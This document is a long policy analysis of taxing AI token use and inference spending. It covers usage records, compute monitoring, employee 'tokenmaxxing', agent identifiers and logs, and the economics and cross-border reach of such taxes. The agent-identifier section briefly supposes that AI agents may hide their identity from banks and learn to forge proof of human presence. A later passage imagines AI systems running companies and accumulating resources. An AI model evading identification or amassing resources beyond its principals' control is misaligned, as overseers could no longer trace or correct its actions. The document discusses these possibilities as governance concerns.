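The readings show the most that employees could have checked. The 200 million tokens that each firm's models write in a month come to about 150 million words. At 240 words a minute, reading them all would take more than 10,000 hours. Five people working 160 hours each have 800 hours, so they could read at most 8 percent of the output even if they did nothing else. They could read a larger share if part of the output is hidden reasoning. This limit hardly matters at the advertising firm, which never uses drafts that no one has read. At the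 purchasing firm, the invoice would be the same whether an employee looked at every payment above $10,000 or at none of them.

The invoice also doesn't show who gave the agents their authority. The purchasing firm's founder may have set a written spending limit, or an employee may have raised the limit without telling anyone. The agents use the same number of tokens whether they choose the cheapest supplier or one that pays a kickback to an employee, so a high token count doesn't show that the owners are getting what they want from AI.

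### When employees pad the count

In 2026 several technology companies found that their employees' token use had little to do with the companies' interests. Executives had begun to treat heavy use as a sign of good performance, and employees responded by using as many tokens as they could, a practice nicknamed "tokenmaxxing".

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". It recorded over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to 虎嗅网's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site that draws partly on American news reports. The leading employee used about 281 billion, which is roughly 400 times the average and more than five times what the insurer in the worked example uses to replace 100 analysts. At a list price of $5 per million, that employee's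 tokens for the month would have cost $1.4 million, though what Meta paid is not public. The leaderboard closed two days after the press found out about it.

Heavy use isn't necessarily waste. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said one engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. Bosworth had argued against any cap on such spending, but neither he nor Mark Zuckerberg was among the 250 people on the list.

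The evidence of padding is clearer at Amazon. The company introduced a ranking based on activity on its AI platform, and employees soon learned to raise their scores by running useless tasks. Amazon shut the ranking down. WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing"* (2026) reports that by October the company was telling employees to stop padding their use, as employers that had encouraged the practice faced very large bills.

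Employees had reason to take such scores seriously. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in May, about a tenth of its staff. Twenty-six employees then sued, alleging that the company had considered token use and AI activity when choosing whom to dismiss, and had continued to measure both while people were on sick or parental leave.

Company invoices can also understate AI use. 虎嗅网 reports that some large Chinese technology firms provide no free tokens, so employees pay for their own subscriptions, which can cost 2,000 yuan a month. The employer's invoices would not include this use.

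Employees padded their counts because their employer rewarded high counts and paid for the use. A tax on tokens would give the employer more reason to stop them. A reporting duty without a tax could make the figures too high or too low. A company that wants investors to think it is advanced might encourage more use. One that has just laid off its claims department might prefer to buy AI through a software supplier, so that less use appears under its own name.

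### What chips reveal about the work

A compute provider usually knows even less than a model provider about the purpose of the work, because its customer is the model provider, not the insurer.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examines what compute providers could tell a regulator, based partly on interviews with six of them. Besides chip time, providers already record who the customer is and which chips it rented. They also monitor electricity use and traffic between machines, and some track how busy each chip is. They can probably tell from these records whether a large job is training or inference and how much computation it used. They don't normally look at the customer's code or data, and without those they can't establish which model is running or what it is for.

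*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes billing records and similar data as the most immediately available layer of monitoring. Such records would be enough to estimate total inference, the figure needed for a statistic or a tax on compute providers.

Researchers have become better at identifying the type of job a chip is running. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it hadn't been trained on. The method doesn't rely on the chip's operator to report measurements, but someone has to install a probe, and the result so far comes from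 a single chip.

The work of both five-person firms would count as inference. Finer distinctions are possible. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cite WAVE, a system that told families of inference jobs apart with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. However, its detailed measurements added 1,200 to 5,300 percent in overhead, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long. The categories are also technical, and the same model reading and writing the same amount of text leaves much the same trace whether the text is an advertisement or a payment order.

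Heim and colleagues describe earlier classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy in research settings, and warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator. A provider that classified 10,000 customers at that rate would mislabel 500. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they use the chips for and investigating doubtful cases. That would help catch a company that says it is doing inference when it is training a model, but it would do little to check a company's claim that its inference is for advertising.

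### What researchers learned by reading the text

Studies of providers' own logs show much more about purpose, but only by classifying what people wrote. Anthropic's Economic Index, first published in February 2025, used an AI system to match millions of conversations with Claude to a US government list of occupational tasks. About 37 percent of them involved computer and mathematical work, mostly programming. In 43 percent of conversations, people handed over a task rather than working on it with the model. A September 2025 edition also covered business customers using Claude through their own software, and for them the share was 77 percent.

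In December 2025, OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to models from many providers, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of 100 trillion tokens. OpenRouter's ordinary records showed which models customers used and how many tokens they consumed. To learn what the tokens were for, the researchers had to classify a sample of about 0.25 percent of the prompts with a classifier. Programming had grown from about 11 percent of tokens to more than half during the year.

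A tax authority could not have derived either result from invoices. The text of the conversations is not always enough either. A conversation in which Claude writes a whole contract memo looks like full automation, even if a lawyer later spends a morning correcting the memo. A classifier could probably recognize that the purchasing firm's model was approving payments, but it would need other records to determine whether the founder had allowed this.

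### Confidentiality

The more a usage record reveals to an authority, the more it would reveal to anyone else who obtained it. Yearly spending on AI is about as sensitive as yearly spending on electricity. A rival could use hourly token counts to estimate how many claims an insurer received after a storm. A burst of late-night use at a law firm, combined with the client project's name, might reveal a merger. The text of prompts and responses could contain medical records, trade secrets or legal advice.

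Many companies already worry about how much their AI suppliers know. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that customers of the leading AI models give them proprietary data on top of paying for tokens. ABC News notes that he was promoting Microsoft's own approach at the time, but Alex Karp of the software company Palantir made a similar complaint about losing intellectual property.

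*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) points out that records of what agents do can amount to records of what their users do. It adds that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because much of their activity passes through a few providers, and that governments or providers could abuse this. Several providers had already responded to business customers' concerns by offering services that keep no logs of inputs and outputs, or keep them only briefly. A rule requiring detailed logs would conflict with those offers, and in Europe the logs could count as personal data.

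Chan and colleagues would therefore limit both the detail and the number of records that an authority can see. The authority might routinely receive only totals, and have to show a compelling need before it could identify a particular user. For the insurer, it would receive a yearly figure for tokens and spending, and the provider would keep the request log for a set period in case a court or independent official approves access. Storing the log is itself a risk, because it can leak even if no authority ever opens it.

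Technical methods could reduce how much an investigator needs to see. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses secure hardware that would let a customer prove a specific fact about a job without showing its code or data. The purchasing firm might prove that its payment software requires a person's approval for payments above $10,000. The firm would have to choose that fact in advance, so the method suits routine checks of a known rule better than an open-ended investigation.

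Each customer's yearly spending seems the most defensible thing to require in a first reporting rule. It would expose little about the customer, and combined with payroll filings it would be enough to identify companies worth a closer look. Monthly token counts by model would add more risk than information, because they are only loosely related to the amount of work done.

### Disclosing layoffs

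Some American legislators want employers to report AI's effect on jobs directly, without a tax. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the token tax bill H.R. 10044, also co-introduced a bill requiring large employers and federal agencies to disclose AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Casar and Foushee, who introduced the tax bill with Jacobs, had earlier proposed that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, study the jobs that AI creates, eliminates or changes. Osmonbekov reports that four senators, two from each party, have introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. It would improve how the federal government tracks layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor and how it forecasts automation's effect on occupations.

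These bills would require the reason for a dismissal, which no meter can record. But the employer would usually give that reason, and few layoffs have a single cause. The insurer could say that it closed the claims department to cut costs and bought the AI afterwards. Other employers might blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, because it sounds better to investors than falling sales.

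Invoices for inference would make employers' statements about AI-related layoffs easier to check. If an employer reports no such layoffs but has just replaced a $10 million payroll with $3 million of inference, the Labor Department could ask it to explain. Invoices would also help the department check the claims of an employer that blames AI for layoffs but has bought very little of it.

Layoff reports would miss companies that never hired people for the work AI does. Both five-person firms might have needed dozens of employees ten years ago, but neither has laid anyone off, so they would have nothing to report. A new insurer that started with AI and no analysts would also have nothing to report.

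### Identifiers and activity logs for agents

Chan and colleagues propose records that would distinguish the purchasing firm from the advertising firm more directly. One is an agent identifier, a label attached to an agent's actions so that the person or company dealing with it knows an AI system is involved. The label can be general or refer to one agent. An "agent card" can accompany it, listing details such as the agent's user, its goals, the tools it may use and the limits on its authority.

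For example, when one of the purchasing firm's agents ordered a payment, the bank would receive the agent's identifier with the order. The agent's card might name the employee who set up the agent and give its limit as $10,000. The bank could refuse an order for $50,000, and would have its own record that an agent had placed each of the 200,000 orders. A service that handles electronic signatures could do the same for contracts. The advertising firm's agents only write drafts for their colleagues, so they would rarely need to identify themselves.

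An activity log goes further and records what an agent received and did. Depending on the risk, it might contain every input and output or only a short summary of each action. The provider's log would show how an agent behaved overall, while the bank's would cover only the payments but would be harder for the firm to alter. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can build agents to record their activities automatically, which makes them in some ways easier to monitor than human employees. It also warns that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring to keep up, and that their inner workings remain obscure.

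A log could show that an employee approved a payment, but not how carefully. If the purchasing firm required its five employees to approve all 200,000 payments and they did nothing else, they would have 14 seconds for each payment. An auditor could detect such quick approvals from the times in the log. To judge whether the payments served the owners, the auditor would still have to compare them with the firm's instructions and with what its clients received in return.

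Identifiers work only if agents use them. An agent can operate a bank's website as a person would, and the bank may not notice. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services could require identification or proof that a human is present for high-risk actions, though agents may learn to forge that proof. They also raise the possibility of requiring such measures only from businesses above a certain size. A threshold based on the number of employees would exempt the purchasing firm, which has a staff of five and makes $100 million a month in payments, but one based on the value of transactions agents can approve would include it.

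## How much labor the base stands for, and what taxing it would do

Payroll taxes take 15.3 percent of an employee's pay. A 3 percent tax on spending for AI that replaced the employee would make up for the lost payroll tax only if the AI cost about five times as much as the employee. If it cost the same, the tax would recover about a fifth of the loss. Companies buy AI because it costs less than an employee, sometimes almost nothing, so the tax would recover even less.

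### The price of a day's work

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. They estimate that a world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. The best agent, which ran GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. The whole set cost $116, or less than $3 a problem.

A 3 percent tax on $3 is 9 cents. If the expert earns as much as one of the insurer's analysts, about $400 a day, payroll taxes on a day's pay are $61.20, or 680 times as much. Collecting $61.20 on a $3 purchase would require a tax rate of about 2,000 percent.

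The comparison favors AI because people had already done much of the work. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher applies known techniques to extend an existing result. Experts had chosen questions worth asking, turned them into calculations and made sure each had an answer that a program could check. In the researchers' experience, agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems or switching to a more promising one. The $3 also excludes the time a person spends writing the request and checking the answer.

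In one respect, the comparison understates the time a human expert would need. One contributor took about a day to adapt his own earlier calculation, but he and his colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days.

Less clearly defined research costs more. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost $27 per attempt on average, and one attempt in twenty cost more than $90. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an early version of the same model had a budget of $300 for each of 68 open conjectures in mathematics. It resolved two and spent the full $300 on each of the other 66 without a verified result.

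A 3 percent tax on those 66 failures would be about $590, compared with $3.49 on all 50 physics problems. A large AI bill may therefore represent very little finished work. Taxing failed attempts isn't unfair, because employers also pay people for unsuccessful work and the government taxes that pay.

The tax also depends on the choice of model. An agent running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the physics problems for $37. It used 27 times as many tokens as the Astra agent, nearly all of them from a cache. At 3 percent, its tax would be about a third of Astra's. If cached tokens were charged in full, Mark Cuban's charge, at its limit of 50 cents per million tokens, would add $19 to Astra's bill and $513 to DeepSeek's.

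### Office and software work

The gap is at least as wide for some office tasks. A person who reads 240 words a minute needs more than an hour and a half to read the 50-page contract from the earlier example. If reading it and writing the memo take half a day, the worker earns $200, and payroll taxes on that pay are $30.60. The model's 16-cent review would be taxed half a cent.

*GDPval* (2025), a broader comparison by OpenAI, tested models on tasks from 44 occupations that took experienced professionals about seven hours on average. OpenAI estimated that the models did the tasks roughly 100 times more cheaply, but it counted only the price of running the models. It left out the cost of supervising them, correcting their mistakes and fitting the results into a company's work.

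In software, where people and AI work together, AI costs more for each dollar of labor it adds. Suppose a developer earns $150,000 a year, or $12,500 a month, and uses $200 of AI a month, a Bain consultant's example for a large company. At JetBrains, engineers who doubled their token use submitted about 10 percent more code changes. If that holds for this developer, and code changes are a fair measure of output, another $200 of AI a month buys work worth $1,250 in pay. This estimate is rough, because engineers may use more AI in weeks when they have more to do anyway.

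| Work | Equivalent pay | AI cost | 3% tax on the AI | Payroll taxes on the pay | AI tax as a share of payroll taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review | $200 | $0.16 | half a cent | $30.60 | 0.02% |
| Physics calculation | $400 | $3 | 9 cents | $61.20 | 0.15% |
| Office task at 1% of a professional's cost | $400 | $4 | 12 cents | $61.20 | 0.2% |
| Extra software output | $1,250 | $200 | $6 | $191 | 3% |
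| Insurer's claims department | $10 million | $3 million | $90,000 | $1.53 million | 6% |

The insurer's $3 million is an assumption. It is much higher relative to pay than the costs of single tasks because running a department involves failed attempts, repeated checks and unusual cases that a benchmark leaves out. No one knows yet where most jobs will fall in this range.

Inference spending is therefore a poor measure of the labor that AI replaces. A million dollars of it could stand for $3.3 million in pay at the insurer's ratio or $133 million at the physicists'. It could also stand for no lost pay, because when a calculation costs $3, a physicist can order dozens that nobody would have paid a colleague to do.

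### What a 3 percent tax would raise

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At that pace, the two companies' combined revenue would be $108 billion a year, and a 3 percent tax on it would raise $3.24 billion.

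Federal payroll taxes brought in about $1.75 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The AI tax would raise about 0.2 percent of that. For a 3 percent tax to match payroll taxes, AI companies would need $58 trillion in annual revenue, nearly twice US GDP.

Most Americans still have jobs, so an AI tax doesn't have to replace all payroll taxes. The $3.24 billion would cover the payroll taxes on about 212,000 people who earned as much as the insurer's analysts, or a little over 0.1% of American workers.

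The estimate is rough. Both companies sell worldwide, so a tax that applied only to American customers would raise less. The estimate is also too low because it leaves out Google, Microsoft and other AI sellers, but adding their revenue would count some sales twice. Anthropic's figures include the full value of sales through partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), and those partners may report some of the same money.

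Growth could soon make any estimate out of date. Anthropic's revenue had been only $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. But even if the two companies' combined revenue grew tenfold, the tax would raise less than 2 percent of what payroll taxes raise now.

Korinek has said that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money". The economist Brian Albrecht quotes him in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) and adds that raising the rate would be a costly way to get more. A tax does economic damage by stopping purchases that would have been worthwhile without it. That damage grows roughly with the square of the rate:

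damage ≈ ½ × e × t² × spending

Here t is the tax rate and e is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If e is 1, a 3 percent tax does damage worth 1.5 percent of the revenue it raises, and a 30 percent tax does damage worth about 15 percent. Raising the same sum at a low rate on a much larger base, such as all consumer spending, would do less damage.

### Why economists would exempt business purchases

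The classic argument against taxing business purchases comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. In 1971 they showed that a government should tax what households buy and earn, but not what companies buy from each other, even if the government needs a lot of money and wants to reduce inequality.

Suppose the insurer can settle a claim with AI for $10 or with an analyst for $10.50. A 10 percent tax raises the cost of the AI to $11, so the insurer chooses the analyst. Settling the claim now takes 50 cents more in resources, and the government collects no AI tax. If the government taxed the insurance policy instead, the insurer would still use the cheaper method and the government would collect revenue.

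Like the gross receipts taxes discussed earlier, a tax on business purchases costs more when several companies are involved. It also compounds, because each sale is taxed on a price that includes tax from the previous one. Suppose a 10 percent tax applies to every sale of AI services. A provider sells $100 of inference to a software company, which pays $110 with tax. The software company adds $100 of its own work and sells the finished claims software to an insurer for $210, plus $21 in tax. The insurer pays $231, of which $31 is tax.

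If one company had done all the work, the price would have been $220, including $20 in tax. The total tax on an input is 21 percent after two taxed sales (1.1 × 1.1 − 1) and 33 percent after three. The two companies could avoid the extra tax by merging, even if they worked better apart.

Albrecht expects AI to become an input to almost everything, so a tax on it would raise costs throughout the economy. Yale economist Pascual Restrepo makes the same objection. He points out that drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection already use AI and would also become more expensive, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026).

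Albrecht also cites the Chamley-Judd result, a finding from the 1980s that governments should not tax capital in the long run because the tax discourages investment and eventually lowers wages. That result is less secure, because Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed in 2020 that it can fail even within the original models.

Diamond and Mirrlees's conclusion also depends on conditions that don't hold in practice: markets are competitive, one company's decisions don't harm others except through prices, and the government can set a separate tax rate for every product and every kind of work. Most economic arguments for an AI tax start from a case where one of these conditions fails.

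### Taxing only final users

Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumer chatbots but exempt AI used in manufacturing or research. They compare a tax on computing hardware to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no role in the analysis.)

The exemption removes most of the AI labor that the tax was meant to reach. At a 10 percent rate, a household that pays $20 a month for a chatbot would owe $24 a year, while the insurer that replaced 100 analysts would owe nothing on its $3 million. The tax would still reach some AI labor, such as a chatbot that a family uses instead of paying an accountant, but it would miss AI that replaces a company's employees.

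The government could still require a report of the insurer's purchases, even though it would not tax them. The exemption would help with this, because the provider would need proof that the buyer was a business, as sellers already do for tax-free wholesale purchases. The provider's records would then show how much the insurer had spent.

Korinek and Lockwood want governments to rely more on taxes on all consumption, which would still tax AI labor through the final product. With a 10 percent consumption tax, a household that buys a $1,000 insurance policy pays $100 in tax whether people or AI systems handle the claims. If AI lowers the price to $930, the tax on the policy falls to $93, but the household can spend the $70 it saves on other taxable things.

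Such taxes take a larger share of income from poorer households because these households spend more of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood would offset this through other parts of the tax and benefit system, or tax high spenders at higher rates.

British insurers already pay tax on the AI services they buy. Insurance is exempt from value-added tax in the UK, so insurers generally can't reclaim the 20 percent VAT on services they buy for that business, while wages carry no VAT. A British insurer with the same $3 million AI bill could pay $600,000 in VAT that it can't recover, more than six times the $90,000 due under a 3 percent tax.

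Consumption taxes might not be enough if AI systems eventually ran companies themselves and put most of the proceeds into more data centers and power plants, because little of that output would reach human consumers. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a later stage of development, in which governments might have to tax the resources that AI systems accumulate.

### Slowing automation on purpose

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers began choosing between taxes before deciding what they wanted to achieve. The case against taxing business purchases assumes that the government wants to raise revenue while affecting companies' choices as little as possible. That reasoning doesn't apply if the government wants the tax to change those choices.

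The Cato Institute (2026) quotes Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, calling a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Ramzanali also lists discouraging layoffs among the possible purposes of an AI tax. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax has a political advantage, because Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while most other legislation can face a filibuster in the Senate.

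But a 3 percent tax would slow automation very little. The insurer spends $10.77 million a year on its analysts, including its half of the payroll taxes, compared with $3 million for the AI. The tax adds $90,000 to the AI bill. The rate would have to be above 259 percent to make the analysts cheaper. For a $3 physics calculation, it would have to be above 14,000 percent. Low rates would matter mainly where AI is barely cheaper than a person, or where an agent uses many tokens to do something of little value.

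The same arithmetic weakens the main objection from the other side. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* warns that a tax could significantly reduce AI's contribution to productivity, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to grow by only 1.4 percent a year until 2035. But a drug company that gets a month of analysis for a few hundred dollars won't give it up over a 3 percent tax. The warning would be more convincing for a much higher rate, or for a tax on data centers, where investors may have thinner margins.

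ITIF also doubts that there is a problem to solve. It argues that labor's share of income has fallen mainly because more income goes to housing and the self-employed, and it estimates that at most 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation. The first argument describes a period before AI could do much office work, so it is weak evidence of how AI will affect the tax base.

#### Lost customers

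Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that companies may automate more than is good even for their own profits. Employees are also customers, so when a company replaces them, they have less to spend and all the companies in the industry lose sales. That company keeps all the savings in wages but bears only part of the lost sales.

In their model, N identical companies decide what share of their jobs to automate, and each further job is harder to automate than the last. Each replaced employee reduces the industry's sales by

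lost sales = λ × (1 − η) × wage

where λ is the share of income that employees spend on the industry's products and η is the share of lost pay that they recover through new jobs or benefits. Each company feels only 1/N of the loss. The tax that corrects the problem is the part it ignores:

tax per automated job = lost sales × (1 − 1/N)

In one of their examples, AI costs 30 percent as much as an employee, the same ratio as at the insurer. Employees spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who are replaced recover 30 percent of their lost pay. Replacing an analyst who earns $100,000 a year therefore reduces the industry's annual sales by $35,000. The insurer bears $5,000 of that loss, and the other six companies bear $30,000, which is the correct annual tax for each replaced analyst. If integrating AI is as difficult as the example assumes, companies automate 65 percent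 of jobs without the tax, although their combined profits would be highest at 35 percent.

The correct tax would be 100 percent of the $30,000 the insurer spends on AI for each analyst, while a 3 percent tax would come to $900. A single rate on AI spending also can't match the correct tax for different kinds of work. Under the same assumptions, the correct tax on a physics calculation that replaces a $400 day of work would be $120, or 4,000 percent of the calculation's $3 price. The model supports a tax on each job automated, but the government would then have to decide which jobs AI had replaced.

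Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on profits wouldn't help. It takes the same percentage of profit however much a company automates, so the most profitable level of automation stays the same. A universal basic income wouldn't change that level either. Retraining would reduce the problem by raising η. If displaced employees ended up earning more than before, companies would automate too little, and the government should subsidize automation instead.

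The size of the effect depends heavily on λ. Insurance analysts don't spend half their income on insurance, and if they spend 5 percent, the correct tax drops from $30,000 to $3,000. One half is more plausible for the whole economy. But at that scale, the savings from automation also go to someone who can spend or invest them, and a central bank can cut interest rates when demand falls. The authors show that the problem remains when owners spend some of their profits in the industry, but their model doesn't show that the problem is large.

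#### When taxing AI helps redistribution

In other models, taxing automation is worthwhile because governments can't redistribute income precisely. Diamond and Mirrlees assume that the government can tax every kind of work separately, but an income tax depends on how much people earn, not on whether AI has hurt their prospects. If automation lowers one group's pay, a tax on the machines can raise that group's wages in a way that an income tax can't.

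In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that a robot tax can be worthwhile as long as people who trained for routine jobs are still working, but should end once they have retired, because younger people can choose other careers. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) cite their own related finding that taxing AI instead of ordinary capital may become optimal once office workers are worse off in the labor market than manual workers.

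Displaced employees may also be unable to borrow while they look for new work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a model by Beraja and Zorzi in which companies automate too quickly because they ignore this hardship. Unlike the lost-customers problem, this one remains even when a company has no competitors.

These models justify a tax for particular groups and periods. None of them implies that 3 percent of AI revenue is the right amount.

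### Two models of a highly automated economy

Growiec and colleagues compare ways of sharing income once AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their framework, production needs both thinking, which people or AI software can supply, and physical capital, such as chips and robots. Software is easy to copy, so it becomes plentiful and its share of income falls towards zero. Chips and robots remain scarce, and their owners end up with nearly all income.

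A token tax that pays for a basic income could reduce inequality at first, perhaps by more than a general capital tax, because so few people own AI companies. In the long run, it is the least effective of the policies compared because little software income is left to tax. Giving everyone a share of the capital works best in this comparison, and a capital tax that pays for a basic income also works.

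This conclusion depends on treating AI software and chips as separate sources of income, but the price of inference covers both. If chips became the scarce part, most of what the insurer paid its provider would go to the owners of the chips, and a percentage tax on the insurer's bill would still apply to that money. The framework is therefore a stronger argument against taxing only the software's profits than against taxing inference spending. It also contains no numerical predictions.

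Wossnig's numbers come from a simulation of 2,000 households in an economy that automates over several hundred periods. In the simulation, robots replace routine workers and AI replaces office workers. A foreign company owns the AI and charges more for it than it costs to run. Wossnig assumes this extra profit is a quarter of the value of AI-related work, or about 13 percent of the country's output. The table shows the results once automation is nearly complete.

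| Tax | Annual revenue, share of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | about 0% | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% on AI fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

Corporate tax raises almost nothing because local companies deduct their AI fees and competition removes their other profits. Without a special tax, the foreign owner uses its AI income to buy up the country's capital. Wossnig considers a per-token charge weak because token counts don't follow profit. The tax on AI revenue is closer to the main part of H.R. 10044.

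If the AI company responds to taxes on its profit by offering less AI, output falls to about four-fifths of its untaxed level. The taxes would then cost the economy more than they raised. Wossnig presents this figure as an illustration and caps the damage the tax can do in each period, so we can't use his model to determine how high the rate should be. His ranking of the taxes is more reliable, since it stayed the same when he varied the assumed profit from 10 to 40 percent of the value of AI-related work.

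The simulation's profits for AI companies are also far above today's. At 13 percent of American output, they would be about $4 trillion a year, while Anthropic and OpenAI together have about $108 billion in annual revenue and are losing money. Wossnig finds that in a country that owns its AI companies, as the United States does, the profit stays at home and the problem becomes inequality, which a wealth tax can reduce.

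### Existing taxes as an alternative

Some critics of an AI tax would rather fix existing taxes. According to PYMNTS, Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson told the Wall Street Journal that companies that replace employees with machines pay less tax in total. He suggested that correcting this could be more effective than a new tax on computing.

In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, a Fortune commentary, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) argue that a token tax would reverse progress in taxation. They say governments once relied on tariffs and taxes on particular goods because these were easy to collect, and could tax income and consumption more broadly as records improved. (Both work at the Tax Foundation, but the views are their own.) Their objection to a narrow base is reasonable, though AI could also undo some of the improvement in records by taking work off payrolls.

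Bunn and Muresiano also doubt that a special fund would reach workers displaced by AI. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade, helped few eligible workers, partly because it was hard to prove what had caused a layoff. Weinberg's proposed fund could run into the same problem. They would instead improve ordinary unemployment insurance, which doesn't require anyone to show that AI caused a layoff.

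The imbalance Brynjolfsson describes is real, but removing it might not save many jobs. The insurer can deduct both wages and AI fees from its taxable profit, so its tax advantage from automating comes mainly from avoiding payroll taxes. If Congress abolished those taxes, at a cost of about $1.75 trillion a year, replacing the 100 analysts would still save the insurer $6.2 million to $7 million, compared with $7.8 million now.

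## Buying inference from abroad

A company can buy inference from a foreign provider as easily as from a domestic one, and nothing passes through customs. A tax on AI use can therefore lose revenue when companies buy from abroad, and the size of the loss depends on what crosses the border.

The American insurer could buy tokens from a foreign provider, such as Mistral in France. It could stay with an American provider that runs its models in Canadian data centers. It could also hire a claims firm in the Philippines that settles the claims with AI and sends back its decisions. In that last case, the insurer would import finished work and might never learn how many tokens the firm used.

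| American tax on | Tokens from a French provider | American provider with Canadian data centers | Claims settled in the Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity or chip time in US data centers | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies only if the model runs in the US |
| Revenue of American providers | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies only if the claims firm uses an American provider |
| Revenue from US customers, wherever the provider is | Applies, if the provider registers | Applies | Doesn't apply |
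| AI spending that American buyers declare | Applies, if the insurer declares it | Applies | Doesn't apply |

A value-added tax, which the United States doesn't have, would apply in all three cases, because it covers the whole price of an imported service whether or not AI produced it.

A tax on data centers is the easiest to avoid. Faivre and Cen warn that taxing their electricity or water could lead AI companies to move computation to wherever the rate is lowest, including offshore. Such a tax also applies to exports, since a data center in Virginia is taxed the same whether its customer is in Ohio or Madrid. Irwin and colleagues object that it would also raise nothing for countries that only buy AI.

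### What keeps customers from switching

Distance adds little delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip between New York and Paris, nearly 6,000 kilometers apart, takes at least 60 milliseconds. A model that generates 100 tokens a second takes 20 seconds to write the contract memo. Even if an agent contacted the model 20 times, the distance would add little more than a second. The delay matters more for voice assistants, because people notice short pauses in conversation.

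Some customers pay extra to keep their data in one country. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged 10 percent more for requests that had to run in the United States. On $3 million of use a year, that surcharge would be $300,000, so an insurer willing to pay it would be unlikely to move its data abroad to avoid a $90,000 tax. Customers who don't pay the surcharge have accepted that their requests may run elsewhere, so their provider could move the work to avoid a data center tax without asking them.

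Moving may save little, though. Electricity makes up less than 1 percent of the contract review's price, so even free electricity abroad would hardly change the bill. A percentage tax on rented chips gives a provider more reason to move. In the earlier example, a 3 percent tax came to $45,000 a year for this one customer.

Privacy law also limits which providers a European insurer can use. The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries without comparable protection, and claims files are full of medical details. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Such rules can exclude particular providers, but the insurer can still buy from many others outside its own country.

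Customers switch models when a cheaper one is good enough. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models grew from about 1 percent of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. But American companies also host these models, so these figures don't show how much data customers sent to China.

### Taxing where the customer is

Palmer Luckey's complaint that a token tax would favor foreign models is correct if only domestic providers pay it. The insurer could then avoid a 3 percent tax by switching to a French provider with the same prices. Irwin and colleagues would base the tax on the customer's location. A provider would owe tax in the country of the user it bills, wherever it runs the model, so French and American providers would owe the same tax on the same sale.

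About 170 countries have a VAT, according to Bloomberg Government, and many already apply it to digital services from abroad. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation would extend VAT to the digital services it doesn't yet cover rather than create a separate tax on AI. Taxes on AI services for consumers could fit into existing consumption taxes, according to Brookings' *Future tax policy*.

A foreign company that sells a chatbot subscription to a consumer in the EU charges VAT at the rate of the customer's country. On a subscription that costs €20 before tax, the VAT is €3.40 in Luxembourg and €5.40 in Hungary. The seller can register in a single EU country and file one return there, and that country passes the money on to the others. The seller normally needs two matching pieces of evidence of where a customer lives, such as a billing address and the country of the bank card.

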